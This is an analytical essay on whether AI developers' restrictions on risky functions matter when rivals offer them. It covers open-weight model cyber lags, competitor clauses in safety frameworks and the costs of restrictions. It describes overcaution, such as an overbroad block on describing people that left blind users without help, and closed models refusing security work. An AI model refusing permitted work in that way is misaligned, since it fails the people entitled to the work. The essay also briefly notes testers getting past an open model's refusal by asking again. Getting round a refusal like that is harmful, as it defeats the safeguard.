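The speed at which Grok produced sexualised images on X suggests that a function built into a popular product can create misuse that niche tools hadn't. Anyone with a suitable computer had been able to run Stable Diffusion, and change its safety settings, since August 2022. Yet the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Some users would have made their images elsewhere, and seeing other people's results on X probably encouraged more requests, so Grok's photo editing may not account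 for the whole increase.

It is harder to tell whether misuse moves to other tools after a developer restricts its own, and nobody seems to have published a measurement. Researchers could have studied this when xAI introduced its paywall, by counting images on X, in the Grok app and on rival services before and after. Without such data, a developer that wants to open a function can assume that 95% of misusers would switch to other tools if it stayed closed, while a critic can assume 40%.

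The quality of a rival's tool also matters, since a worse one produces less convincing fakes or fails at harder attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that caused excitement in June 2026. CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the UK's AISI reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

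Price gives less protection, because some open-weight models are much cheaper to run. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of long simulated attacks at advertised prices. One run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

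The marginal-risk argument also becomes self-fulfilling when every company uses it. In an invented example, three companies have 300 misusers each. If one company blocks the function and 90% of its misusers move to the other two, it prevents 30 cases of misuse, so each company can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little. If all three block it at once and half of the 900 misusers give up rather than find another tool, the joint restriction prevents 450 cases, five times the 90 expected from adding up the three separate estimates. Each company that opens the function also gives misusers another place to go, which strengthens the next company's case for opening it.

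### How long can withholding delay access?

If no rival offers a function yet, withholding it delays public access until someone else matches it. That delay was short for image generators, as Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public 138 days after OpenAI unveiled DALL·E 2.

For language models, researchers estimate the delay by measuring how long ago the best closed models scored as well as the best open-weight models do now. Open-weight models are the relevant comparison because restrictions on them don't last. AISI's testers met few refusals from them, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a cyber task, the testers asked again.

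| Published | Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Combined cyber score | 6–7 months |

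The May figure is an average. Epoch AI puts the difference at 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October figures come from summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the newest of them is about GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also asked the models to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

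AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months, so its own measurements suggest the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't contradict this, since it comes from different tests and a different model.

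These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could mean a real one of nearly eight. But the private results may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

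AISI also warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A seven-month lag would have given attackers an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview by early November, but an average lag doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to match one exceptional model.

### What can people do with a few months?

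AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. OpenAI makes a related case in its cybersecurity plan, where it expects advanced cyber skills to spread quickly beyond a few American laboratories and wants trusted defenders to have wide access to the tools. This argument also supports selling to more customers, but AISI has nothing to sell, and its figures point in the same direction.

Preparation helps only if defenders get their repairs to users in time. Mozilla, for example, publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads a change can work out which flaw it repairs. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. An attacker using this method doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws,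 because the defenders have already found the flaws.

The months gained by restricting a function are most valuable to organisations that use them to release fixes faster. If a hospital updates its computers twice a year, a four-month restriction may end before its next update.

Voice cloning is different because rivals were already selling it when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine. OpenAI's advice that banks stop using voice authentication to protect accounts was useful, but withholding Voice Engine couldn't give banks time to make the change before cloning became available. The publicity may have helped them more than the withholding did.

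### What do the written rules say about rivals?

Some developers have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards only if

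- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are stricter than the criticism suggests, but they still allow a drop almost to the level of a careless rival. To use invented figures, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 81% and still be more protective, provided it concluded that misusers would otherwise go to the rival. A third company with the same clause could then do the same, and several careful companies could end up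 only slightly more protective than the careless one. Real safeguards are harder to rank on one scale, so outsiders would find it difficult to check whether a company had kept its promise to stay "more protective".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, also considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI more willing to approve a model even if the company does not use the clause about adjusting safeguards.

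Neither rule applies to most of the functions OpenAI has withheld, because its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework, and voices, faces and erotic conversation were never among its categories of severe harm. OpenAI has published no rule on how much a rival's product should count in decisions about these functions.

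OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has no clause on loosening safeguards because of rivals. One of its thresholds also rules out the marginal-risk argument. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's new model can't lower the tier of OpenAI's. By contrast, the lowest tier for cyberattacks covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

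OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly used its clause on rivals, and in 2026 it tightened its safeguards instead. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security for training and testing, including monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also said that the Preparedness Framework would change to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, but a new version doesn't seem to have appeared yet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's requirements slow its releases and had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

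Anthropic changed its rules instead of using an exception, dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026. The pledge had covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

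OpenAI's clause concerns marginal risk, meaning whether the harm is already possible elsewhere, while Anthropic argues that a company which pauses loses its influence over what happens next. That argument would justify continuing even if Anthropic's model added a great deal of risk, as long as a worse company would otherwise take the lead.

The change was less sudden than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the drafting of the new policy, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July update.

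Google DeepMind and Meta also took other developers into account in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Meta's strictest threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched what people could already get elsewhere might not count. Under a rule like Meta's, a rival's release can move a model below the threshold without the developer having to announce an exception.

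All these rules cover whole models and catastrophic harm. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept individual functions restricted after rivals offered them, though no written rule required it.

### What restrictions cost people with good reasons

Jang argued that nobody sees the useful things a restriction prevents. But some of these losses are visible, and the people affected often have more at stake than an image they couldn't make.

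In 2024 doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They copied her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Because the model needs only 15 seconds of speech, it can help people who never thought to record themselves while they were well. OpenAI gave access to this programme and a few others, but not to anyone else who might have used the model in the same way.

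The consent recording that OpenAI now requires could exclude the same patient, because someone who can't speak can't read the phrase aloud. OpenAI may make exceptions, but its public instructions don't mention any. It could accept other proof of consent for such patients, such as a doctor's confirmation, but it would have to check each case by hand.

Blind people also lost information they wanted when Be My Eyes stopped describing people and blurred their faces during the trial of GPT-4's image input. OpenAI's system card records that they wanted to know what the people they met looked like and what was in their own photographs, as a sighted person would at a glance. Testers requested roughly 25,000 descriptions a day. If one in ten involved a person (an invented share), the restriction would have made about 2,500 answers a day less useful.

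That harm arose because the block was so broad. A model that describes people but refuses to identify them could tell a woman whether her friend is smiling and still protect strangers' privacy. Rivals' products barely affect the decision to allow descriptions. Face-search services could already name strangers in 2023, which weakened the case for refusing to identify people, but blocking descriptions protected few people even before such services existed.

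Rivals also reduce the harm a restriction does to honest users, which defenders of the marginal-risk argument tend to leave out. If a fraudster can easily buy voice cloning from another company, so can a patient, and the restriction does little good and little harm. Restrictions have the worst balance of good and harm when misusers switch suppliers more readily than honest users do, which may be common. Unlike a criminal, a hospital cares whether a start-up protects medical data, and it may need months to approve a new supplier. Security teams face the same problem when a closed model refuses their work and an open-weight one doesn't, because their employer may forbid the open-weight model while attackers use it freely.
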